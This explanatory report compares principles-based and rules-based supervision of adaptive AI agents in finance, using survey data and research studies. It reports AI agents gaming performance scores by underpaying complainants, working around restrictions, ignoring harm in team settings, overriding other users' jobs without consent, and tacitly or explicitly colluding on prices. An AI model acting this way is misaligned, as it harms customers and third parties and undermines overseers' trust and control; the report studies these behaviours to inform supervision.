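# Principles-based and rules-based supervision of autonomous AI in finance

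## What rules, principles and adaptive agents are

Financial supervision is a public authority's continuing oversight of banks, insurers, brokers and other licensed firms. Supervisors take two broad approaches. Under a principles-based approach, the authority tells firms what outcome to achieve, lets them choose the method and judges the result afterwards. Switzerland and the United Kingdom mostly take this approach. Under a rules-based approach, the authority specifies in advance what firms must and must not do. The European Union and the United States do this for automated trading, and the EU's AI Act does it for some uses of AI in credit and insurance.

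Principles-based and rules-based supervision both developed around human staff and software that mostly did the same thing until somebody changed it. Banks have now begun to use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and may behave differently a year after the bank tests them.

### Three ways to prevent one accident

Suppose a brokerage firm uses software to send orders to a stock exchange. One danger is that the software mistakenly sends an order far too large, which moves the price and loses the firm a great deal of money. The authority has three instruments for addressing this risk.

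A rule is a requirement whose content an authority sets before the conduct takes place. The authority can require that no single order exceed, say, £5 million. Anyone who can see the order can check it against this cap.

A regulator can set a principle, for example that a firm must have adequate controls over its trading. A principle is as binding as a rule, but it is general, and people settle what "adequate" means only when they apply it to a particular firm, with its own software and volume of business.

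The authority can instead send the heads of all trading firms a letter on good practice. The letter might recommend a cap for each trader, a second cap for the whole desk and a monthly review of both. This is guidance, a supervisor's published account of what it expects, and it is not usually binding in itself.

Suppose the software splits a mistaken £20 million order into four hundred orders of £50,000 and sends them all within a minute. No order comes near the cap, so the firm has complied with the rule. It is still an open question whether its controls were adequate, and a supervisor will want to know if anyone was watching the total. Ignoring the letter's advice about a cap for the whole desk would not by itself break the law, but the firm would have more to explain.

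The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of UK financial firms, publishes a Handbook that contains both binding rules and guidance. Firms need not follow the guidance. But under the *Reader's Guide* (2024) to the Handbook, if a firm does follow it in the circumstances it contemplates, the FCA treats the firm as having complied with the underlying requirement. A cautious compliance officer therefore has good reason to treat much of the guidance as a rule. The Handbook also contains evidential provisions, which fall between rules and guidance. Breaking one is not an offence in its own right, but the FCA may rely on the breach as tending to show that the firm has broken the binding rule behind it. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA may give guidance on the Act, on its own rules and on any other matter where it thinks guidance desirable.

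Every real regime mixes the three. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the trade body for the UK technology industry, describes the country's framework as principles-based. Yet the FCA's Handbook, which opens with a short set of fundamental obligations for all firms, goes on to long sourcebooks of day-to-day requirements for mortgages, insurance, consumer credit and the safekeeping of clients' money. The mixture runs the other way too, since the EU's detailed rules on automated trading start from a general duty to have effective systems and risk controls. "Principles-based" and "rules-based" describe where the weight of a regime lies. (Lawyers add a small confusion of their own: the FCA's general principles for firms are legally "rules" as well, because the FCA made them under the same rule-making power. The distinction that matters for AI agents is when someone settles the content.)

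### Regulation, supervision and enforcement

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calls regulation and supervision "distinct, but complementary, activities" in *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities*, although in everyday speech "regulation" covers everything a financial authority does. Regulation is setting the rules within which institutions operate. Institutions then set up internal practices to comply, and supervision is inspecting them, on site and from a distance, to see whether they do. The San Francisco Fed, one of the system's regional banks, adds that supervisors also assess each bank's financial condition. Enforcement is punishing breaches. In the brokerage example, writing the £5 million cap is regulation, visiting the firm to ask how it monitors its orders is supervision, and fining it after the accident is enforcement.

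One authority often handles rulemaking, supervision and enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* lists all three among the Federal Reserve's powers over the largest US banks. The distinction still matters, because an authority can write good requirements but supervise compliance badly.

The choice between principles and rules matters for AI in particular because most of the requirements already exist. Financial regulation in the developed economies is broadly technology-neutral, so a bank's duties stay the same whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent does the work. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article on the website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, concludes from this that effective oversight of AI depends more on better supervision than on new regulation. It recommends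 that supervisors explain how existing requirements apply to AI rather than write rigid new ones. The EU's legislators took a different position on principles and rules when they wrote the AI Act.

### What makes an agent adaptive

A bank might use software to help customers earn more on their savings. A simple program could alert customers whenever a better account becomes available. A statistical model could predict which customers would welcome the alert. In both cases the customer still decides whether to switch and moves the money.

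An AI agent takes over those last steps. The customer gives it a goal, such as keeping £2,000 available and earning as much as possible on the rest. The agent checks the balance, compares accounts, opens a new one and transfers the money, then repeats the process when conditions change. Such agents usually run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that can also plan and send instructions to other software. An adaptive agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal and whose behaviour can change after it is approved.

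Approval here usually means the bank's own sign-off. In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, FCA staff discuss with firms how they test and monitor AI systems in live markets, but the firms run the tests and the FCA does not approve, audit or endorse the systems at the end. So when an agent's behaviour moves away from what the bank approved, there may be no official record of the approved behaviour.

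The behaviour can move in four ways.

The data an agent works with can change even if the agent doesn't. Suppose the bank tested its savings agent during two years of high interest rates, when moving money almost always earned customers more. Rates then fall, and the gain from a transfer no longer covers the penalty for leaving a fixed-term account early. If the agent keeps moving money, customers will lose money. Specialists call this model drift, a change in a model's performance over time because the data or the world has changed. techUK lists "behavioural drift" among the problems that UK financial firms are working on.

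The bank or its vendor can also update the model. A bank knows when it updates its own model but may know much less about a vendor's updates. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that, in a survey by the UK authorities, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. More than half had difficulty extending their model risk management (inventory, testing and review) to vendors' products. One faulty update could also reach several institutions at once, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 warns in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

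New tools and permissions also expand what an agent can do, even if the model is identical to the one the bank tested. The savings agent that could only suggest a transfer might be given authority to make one, or access to the customer's investment account. An agent that chooses one of five tools at each of four steps has 625 possible sequences, and a sixth tool raises that to 1,296, before counting any variation in customers or market conditions. Nobody can try every path, which is why the OECD article describes testing before deployment as insufficient for agents by definition.

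Finally, other agents respond to it. Suppose several million people have savings agents, supplied by different firms, and one bank raises its rate by a tenth of a point. Every agent does what its customer asked, and other banks lose deposits within hours. The Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches over the stability of the UK financial system, is concerned that agents could speed up flows of deposits and investments even when each system works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall has warned that trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the committee cited recent incidents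 as evidence that both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics" are hard to control.

An update made inside the bank, or a new permission, normally appears in the bank's change log, and the bank can retest the agent when it sees the entry. Shifting data and the reactions of other agents produce no entry, because nobody at the bank has done anything. Whether the bank learns of a vendor's update depends on what the contract requires the vendor to disclose. A bank that retests its agents only when somebody edits them will therefore miss many of the problems that can arise.

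### How much autonomy agents have now

The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) sets out the results. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The regulators asked how much freedom the agents had:

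| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares overlap because one firm can have several kinds of agents. The "predefined rules" in the second row are limits the firm sets for its agents, not a regulator's rules. The 2% share is about two of the 105 firms.

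Most of these agents help staff with office work or write code. Some 16% of the firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% either did so or planned to. Fewer firms used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. For each of these tasks, at most 9% of firms used agents or planned to within the coming year. 凤凰网, citing a *Financial Times* report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

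The sample is small, the firms described themselves, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only. The figures also do not show a trend in autonomy. The 2024 survey also reported 2%, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), but that was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, whereas the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The results do suggest that savings agents with unrestricted control over customers' money are still rare in the UK, while agents that act within limits are already common. A firm can turn a limited agent into an unrestricted one by granting it a permission.

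### Five tests for a regime

A regime is all the requirements, guidance, supervision and enforcement that apply to a firm. Whether it can keep track of an adaptive agent depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the regime cover conduct that nobody foresaw? The £5 million cap does not reach four hundred small orders. The duty to have adequate controls does.

2. Does someone notice it? Since no one can test every path in advance, somebody has to keep watching after launch, whether at the bank, at the vendor or at the authority. In the UK survey 94% of the firms that answered in full had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and the same went for periodic reviews of their systems.

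3. Can someone stop it in time? Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the new risk lies primarily in "the ability for something to be done at pace", in an interview that The Star carried in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). An examiner who visits twice a year cannot halt a run of transfers that takes ninety seconds. That takes a control inside the firm: a hard limit, which blocks an action automatically, or a stop control, which halts the whole system at once. A person who approves each step is another safeguard, though the OECD article rates human control as a limited way of checking everything an agent might do.

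4. Is someone answerable? Customers need somebody to compensate them, and the authority needs somebody to hold to account. The Financial Policy Committee regards accountability, liability and compensation for agents' transactions as unresolved. Before anyone can assign blame, the firm must be able to show which system started a transaction, whom it was acting for and what authority it had. UK regulators rely on duties that predate agents, chiefly the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally answerable, and the Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

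5. Can firms know in advance what the regime requires of them? A firm that cannot tell may keep a useful agent off the market, or release a harmful one in good faith. Many firms, according to the OECD article, find it hard to explain how keeping a "human in the loop" should work in practice, and others struggle to decide what level of fairness is enough. This question pulls against the one about unforeseen conduct. The duty to have adequate controls reaches the four hundred small orders because it is so general, and for the same reason a firm that reads it beforehand learns little about what to build.

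## What agents do that nobody specified

AI agents already do things that neither their developers nor their users specified or foresaw. This emergent behaviour can arise from training, an update, or interactions between agents. A bank may catch the kinds that come from a single agent by testing and monitoring its own system. Other kinds appear only when several agents interact, and those that appear only between agents from different firms are the hardest for a supervisor to reach.

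### One agent and its score

A bank cannot write down everything it wants from an agent, so it picks something it can measure. Suppose an agent handles complaints, and the bank scores it on the share that customers agree to close within a week. The agent could raise its score by fixing problems faster or by offering £50 to anyone who closes a complaint at once. A customer whom the bank overcharged by £30 would gain £20 from the offer, but one who lost £4,000 through the bank's mistake, and accepted because she didn't know how much she could claim, would end up £3,950 short. If fixing problems closes 60% of complaints within a week and the offer closes 85%, any process that pushes the agent towards higher scores will push it towards the offer. The bank's dashboard would then show an improvement, even though the agent was underpaying some customers, which nobody told it to do.

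Making an agent more capable does not fix this, because a more capable agent is also better at finding ways to raise the score. Restrictions have a similar weakness when getting around one is the quickest way to finish the job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

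Trading models are usually scored on profit. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out the views of its Financial Policy Committee, raises the possibility that a model could learn that it earns more during market stress and act to make stress more likely. Trading firms that used neural networks at the time mostly ran them inside rules-based systems with a person involved, partly because such models can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data.

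Supervising one agent in one bank is still a fairly familiar problem. A reviewer can sample closed complaints and compare what customers received with what the bank owed them.

### Teams inside one firm

Firms have begun to split work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of well-behaved agents also behaves well as a group. It compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. The team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model.

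One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, much as a bank's agents would if a duty to customers conflicted with a sales target.

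The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and 5 points or less on the remaining two. On a second job, a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A bank could not have predicted how a team would behave on one job from how the same model behaved alone, or from how a team behaved on the other job.

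The transcripts suggest a reason. Agents that each worked on one piece of the sepsis software often never ran the whole program on real data, so none of them saw it sending sick patients home. When an agent did see this, it was more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from the study of bystanders in emergencies. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the news recommender, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one model.

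Adding a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The best remedy combined a written safety specification from the project manager with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The Senior Managers Regime applies a similar idea to people. All five models came from Anthropic and the goals were impossible by design, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about a real back office. But a bank that approves a model after testing one agent has not tested how several agents behave together.

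### Agents that serve different people

A bank can name a safety lead for its own agents, but nobody can easily name one for agents that belong to different people, such as the savings agents of several million customers.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied small versions of this situation. In each of 77 scenarios, a group of users shared something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for getting code into a software release. The researchers compared one coordinator acting for all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent, testing up to five models in each setting.

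Separate agents that could message each other did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. Some of the largest gaps were in the setting where 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs they wanted to run. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could not. Agents in larger groups were also less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

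Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an overseer who watched only the total score would have marked them as successes.

Different remedies worked in different settings. At the clinic, three standing instructions to every agent raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the group bookings, instructions not to override other users helped less. Agents there often failed because they placed the order before reading their messages. The researchers added a check to the booking platform that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and reran bookings that had failed. Opus 5 honoured the user's request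 in 73% of reruns with the check and 46% without it. The check is a hard limit in the platform that all the agents share. In finance, its counterpart would be in an exchange or a payment system.

Language models wrote the scenarios and judged whether users had consented, and nobody compared those judgments with human ones. But the researchers scored the outcomes mechanically from logs. They also cite harm outside the laboratory, including the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

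### How algorithms reach high prices without communicating

The agents in *Worse Together* failed to coordinate when coordination would have helped everyone. Pricing raises the opposite problem, because customers benefit when sellers do not coordinate.

Two hypothetical firms exchange currency for travellers, and each can charge a low fee or a high one. Each earns £10,000 a day if both charge the low fee and £15,000 if both charge the high fee. If only one charges the low fee, it takes most of the customers and earns £20,000, while the other earns £5,000. On any single day, each firm earns more by charging the low fee, whatever the other does.

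The sums change when the firms meet every day. Suppose each charges the high fee until the other cuts, and the low fee from then on. A firm that cuts earns £20,000 once and £10,000 a day afterwards. Let δ be the value today of a pound that arrives tomorrow. In thousands of pounds, holding the high fee pays if

15/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ 0.5. Any firm that values tomorrow's pound at 50p or more does better by holding. Economists call this tacit collusion: the fear of retaliation keeps prices high, and nobody has to agree to anything.

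People can work this out in advance. A learning algorithm can arrive at the same place by trial and error. The classic example is Q-learning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The algorithm keeps a table of scores, one for each fee it could charge after each combination of yesterday's fees. It begins by trying fees more or less at random.
2. After each day it updates the score Q of the fee it just charged, using Q ← (1 − α)Q + α(profit + δ × best score available tomorrow). The number α sets how fast it learns. Because of the last term, a fee's score also reflects what tends to follow it.
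3. Undercutting scores well at first. But the rival's algorithm is learning too, and it finds that a low fee pays best when the other firm's fee is low. So several days of low profit tend to follow a cut, and they drag down the score for cutting. A day at £20,000 and three days at £10,000 make £50,000, against £60,000 for holding.
4. Both algorithms experiment less and less, and settle on high fees. If one does cut, the other cuts as well, and over the following days the two climb back up.

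Neither algorithm has sent a message, and neither firm's code mentions the rival's interests.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to. They simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. Under the assumed demand, competing firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds. But critics doubted that firms would use such algorithms, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

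Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 setting the prices. Two agents competed for 300 rounds, in 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. They saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves but not message each other. The instructions did not mention that the rival was a computer. Both sets made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, while the second repeated the point about profit. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the second, where the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

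The researchers then reset the simulation to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. A ban on telling agents to collude would have covered neither set of instructions, and the one that led to the highest prices reads like ordinary commercial advice.

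Agents can also avoid competing with each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which language-model agents chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them.

### Whether the result survives a realistic market

Collusion is relatively easy between two identical sellers, but real markets usually have more than two firms, and those firms differ in their software, data and patience. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions one at a time, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

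| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
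| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the arithmetic of the currency firms. A short-sighted seller has a low δ, so it gains more by cutting its price. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell whether the rival has cheated, and so cannot punish it. With more sellers, each has more customers to win by undercutting. Two results are less reassuring. Three agents raised prices further than two did, although they took longer. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

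The two research groups do not fully agree. Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when the firms used different pricing agents, while Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with Q-learning prevented lasting coordination. Whether coordination lasts probably depends on how the agents differ. There is little evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that firms' markups grew faster after they adopted AI pricing, though that could happen without collusion, for instance if the software is better at judging what customers will pay.

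On this evidence, the danger is greatest where a few similar sellers can all see each other's prices. Many savings and insurance markets have far more than five sellers, but some financial markets, such as dealer markets for thinly traded bonds, have fewer.

### Traders that hold back

Collusion looks different in securities trading, where a trader profits from knowing something that the market does not. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth £1 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares bought push the price up by 10p. If each buys 2,500 shares, the price rises by 50p, and each makes 50p a share, or £1,250. But each could make more by buying more shares while the other holds back. If both do so, they end up buying about 3,333 shares each, the price rises by 67p, and each makes only £1,111.

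Two traders who hold back earn more at everyone else's expense. The people who sell to them get a lower price, and that price reflects only half of what the traders know instead of the two-thirds it could have.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a much richer model of such a market, based on a standard 1985 theory of trading, and had Q-learning algorithms trade in it repeatedly. The algorithms learned to earn more than competing traders would, "without agreement, communication, or intent". In one of the two ways this happened, the algorithms learned to respond when the price suggested that somebody had traded too heavily. They then traded heavily themselves for a while, which wiped out the gain from doing so.

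In other cases the algorithms shared a flaw in how they learned. A large trade can lose money by chance when unrelated buying or selling moves the price against it. An algorithm that lowers its estimate of large trades after a few such losses may never try them again. If every trader's algorithm learns this way, they all avoid large trades and all earn more. An investigator looking for threats or punishments would find none, because the extra profits come from the shared flaw.

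The result comes from simulations, and few firms yet let AI trade on its own. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

### Agents that react alike

Agents can also cause trouble without any strategy, by doing the same thing at the same time. When a price falls, one fund's agent can limit the fund's losses by selling, but if a hundred agents sell at once, the price falls further and forces others to sell. This happened in markets long before AI agents, including in the 2010 Flash Crash.

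The Bank of England argued in 2025 that AI could make this more common if many firms rely on a few vendors' models, on the same data, or on designs that have become similar. A similar problem could develop more slowly in lending, where a hidden error in a widely used component could lead many banks to underestimate the same risk and underprice loans, as many did before the 2008 crisis. The Bank also said that AI might help firms manage risk, and that more tailored portfolios could make investors less alike.

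In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), language-model agents and people received the same warning and chose between routes. The agents kept avoiding the less crowded road. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The paper attributes the agents' results to the combination of similar models and shared information. People seem to have done better because their responses varied, although the experiment did not isolate that effect.

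*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with 24 groups of nine agents. Each agent could ask for resource A, ask for resource B or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents asked for A and at least two asked for B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number in their instructions, while in the other, each saw a different number. Across the whole experiment, the two conditions used the same set of instructions.

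For one model, the agents asked for A 160 times out of 216 when the numbers matched and 158 times when they differed, so individually they behaved almost identically. But when the numbers differed, nine groups finished all their jobs, because the choices within a group were more mixed. For example, if every agent in three groups chooses A and every agent in a fourth chooses B, 75% of requests go to A and no group finishes. If seven agents in every group choose A and two choose B, 78% of requests go to A and all four groups finish.

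A bank or supervisor that tests agents one at a time would see almost no difference between these two situations. In finance, such a test might show one bank's agent selling shares in three crises out of four, which may be sensible, but it would not show whether other banks' agents sell in the same three.

Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament in April that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, potentially rapidly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which agent design features produce herding. In the June speech, Breeden raised the idea of market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

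### Agreement, intent and patterns across firms

Much of this conduct is hard to punish under existing law. Competition law in the US, the EU and the UK forbids rivals to agree on prices, but generally allows a firm to watch its rivals' public prices and set its own accordingly. EU and UK law also cover "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement but still require some form of contact between the firms. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested had no such contact; they saw prices and were instructed to make money.

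Agents sometimes contact each other to coordinate prices. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a vending business against rival agents, proposed common prices to them and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A manager who sent that proposal would be inviting competitors to join a cartel. But *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that a court may be unable to attribute intent to the agent in the traditional sense. When agents communicate through channels that people do not read, investigators may also struggle to notice collusion, let alone tell an explicit deal from a tacit one.

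Market manipulation raises a similar difficulty. US authorities generally have to show that a trader meant to mislead the market or was reckless about it. EU and UK market abuse rules can apply without proof of intent, but they target conduct such as false signals, artificial prices and deception. The two traders who each bought 2,500 shares sent no false signal. They bought fewer than they could have, which is usually lawful.

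The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) criticizes the research in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement with a suggestion of wrongdoing, so there can be none without agreement or intent. That is a reasonable description of how the law uses the word, but the people on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

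Authorities have some ways to act when there is no agreement between firms. They can target the conditions that make high prices possible. Keppo and colleagues connect their finding on unequal data with the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. That case was about competitors sharing information. Authorities can also insist that firms understand their own systems. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

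Both routes still apply to individual firms, and a duty on one firm may not cover a pattern that exists only across several. Suppose three dealers in a thinly traded bond each use a pricing agent, and over six months the gap between their buying and selling prices doubles. A supervisor reviews one dealer, which produces its test results, instructions to the agent and logs. These show that the agent watched the market, set profitable prices and stayed within every limit. The other two dealers can produce similar evidence. The supervisor can question each dealer under the duty to have adequate controls, but would find it difficult to name a control that any one of them lacked. If the supervisor tells one dealer to charge less, that may start the price war its agent had learned to avoid.

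The Financial Policy Committee noted in *Financial Stability in Focus* that the financial system can be at risk even when each firm manages its own risks well, because firms may have neither the information nor the incentive to consider their combined effect. Seeing the pattern in the bond market requires prices from all three dealers, and learning that agents caused it also requires knowing which systems each dealer was running. The committee's 2025 plan for monitoring AI relied on surveys, market data and conversations with firms, and listed reports of AI incidents as a possible future source.

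## Why rules suit some harms and principles others

An authority that wants to prevent runaway orders, inadequate compensation for complaints or high prices that arise without any agreement must decide how much to settle in advance. Lawyers and economists studied that choice long before banks had AI agents, and part of the answer depends on cost.

### Paying early or paying often

With a rule, the authority works out most of what a requirement means in practice once, before anyone acts. With a principle, each firm works out some of this when deciding how to act, and the supervisor works out more when judging what the firm did. Kaplow (1992) built an economic analysis on this difference in *Rules Versus Standards*, using "standards" to mean principles. Rules typically cost more to create, and standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same question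 comes up often.

In symbols, let R be the cost of writing the rule and S the cost of writing the principle, and let r and s be the costs of applying each of them once. If the requirement applies N times before the authority has to rewrite it, the rule costs R + Nr in total and the principle costs S + Ns. The rule is cheaper when

R − S < N(s − r).

The left side is the extra cost of writing the rule, and the right side is what the rule saves over its lifetime.

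Suppose an authority wants to stop savings agents from moving customers' money in ways that hurt them. It could write a rule listing the tests that every agent must pass, which would cost £2 million in research, consultation and drafting. Or it could write a principle that agents must serve their customers' interests, for £0.2 million. Judging an agent under the principle costs £500 more per review than checking it against the list, counting both the firm's and the supervisor's time. The rule costs £1.8 million more to write, so it takes 3,600 reviews to recover the difference. If 300 firms each release four versions of their agent a year, each reviewed once, the rule breaks even after three years. If the authority has to rewrite it after two, the principle would have been £0.6 million cheaper.

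Faster model change has two opposing effects on this answer. If firms release a new version every month, 3,600 reviews take only a year, but the list also goes out of date sooner, since tests written for agents that suggest transfers may not fit agents that make them. With 300 firms, the rule has to outlast twelve versions from each, whether that takes three years or one. If the supervisor still reviews each firm four times a year while the agents change monthly, faster change shortens the rule's life without adding reviews. A list that lasts eighteen months then gets 1,800 reviews, half of what it needs.

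A fixed limit becomes cheaper if the requirement applies to every decision instead of every version. Suppose each of the 300 agents makes 10,000 decisions a day, and judging a decision on its merits costs 10p more than checking it against the limit. The limit would then save £300,000 a day and recover its extra cost of £1.8 million in six days. Even if it lasted only a month, it would save five times that cost.

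A fast-changing agent can be poorly suited to a written list of tests but well suited to a fixed limit on each action. Whether supervisors should look at each action or at the agent as a whole depends on the harm. An order that is far too large can be identified from the order itself, and it has to be stopped within milliseconds. Unfair settlements of complaints are visible only across many customers, so somebody has to review the agent's overall conduct. Law professor Cristie Ford gives trading rules as an example of requirements that apply often enough to justify the cost of writing them, in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010).

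AI could also make principles cheaper to apply. If an AI system did most of the reviewing and cut the extra cost of a review under the principle from £500 to £50, the list of tests would need 36,000 reviews to break even, or thirty years at 1,200 a year. This saves money only if the system judges well, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems.

### The cost of mistakes

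The comparison so far assumes that the rule and the principle both give the right answer. But a rule can forbid harmless conduct or allow harmful conduct that nobody thought to forbid. Under a principle, mistakes happen when a firm guesses wrong about what the principle requires or an examiner misjudges.

Suppose the list of tests passes one more harmful version in every hundred than a supervisor using judgement would, and each harmful version costs customers £100,000. The list then causes an average loss of £1,000 a review and saves only £500, so the net loss grows with every review. The two sides balance when the list passes one extra harmful version in two hundred. If the supervisor's examiners are poor, the list may pass fewer harmful versions than they do, which would make it both cheaper and safer. The list's error rate will also change over time, because the authority wrote it for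 that year's agents and it fits them a little less well after every update.

The size of the worst mistake matters as much as the size of the average one. A maximum order size might block 200 legitimate orders a year at a cost of £1,000 each, or £200,000 in total. If it also prevents a £50 million accident that would otherwise happen once a century, it saves an average of £500,000 a year. The limit is then worth having even though it blocks 20,000 legitimate orders for every accident it prevents.

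### How thresholds invite evasion

Thresholds also change the conduct they measure. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, gives the example of a rule that allows firms one business day to carry out any order for fewer than 10,000 securities. The rule is meant to ensure that customers are treated fairly, but a firm that wants more time can combine several small orders into one large enough to escape it, which lawyers call creative compliance. The rule can also hurt an honest firm's customers, some of whom would get a better price if the firm spread the order over several days. The authority can add definitions and exceptions, but each one creates new gaps and inconsistencies, and past a certain point, making the rules more precise makes their application less certain.

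In that example, someone at the firm reads the rule and looks for a way round it. An optimiser, meaning any system that searches for whatever raises its score, can get round a rule without anyone trying to.

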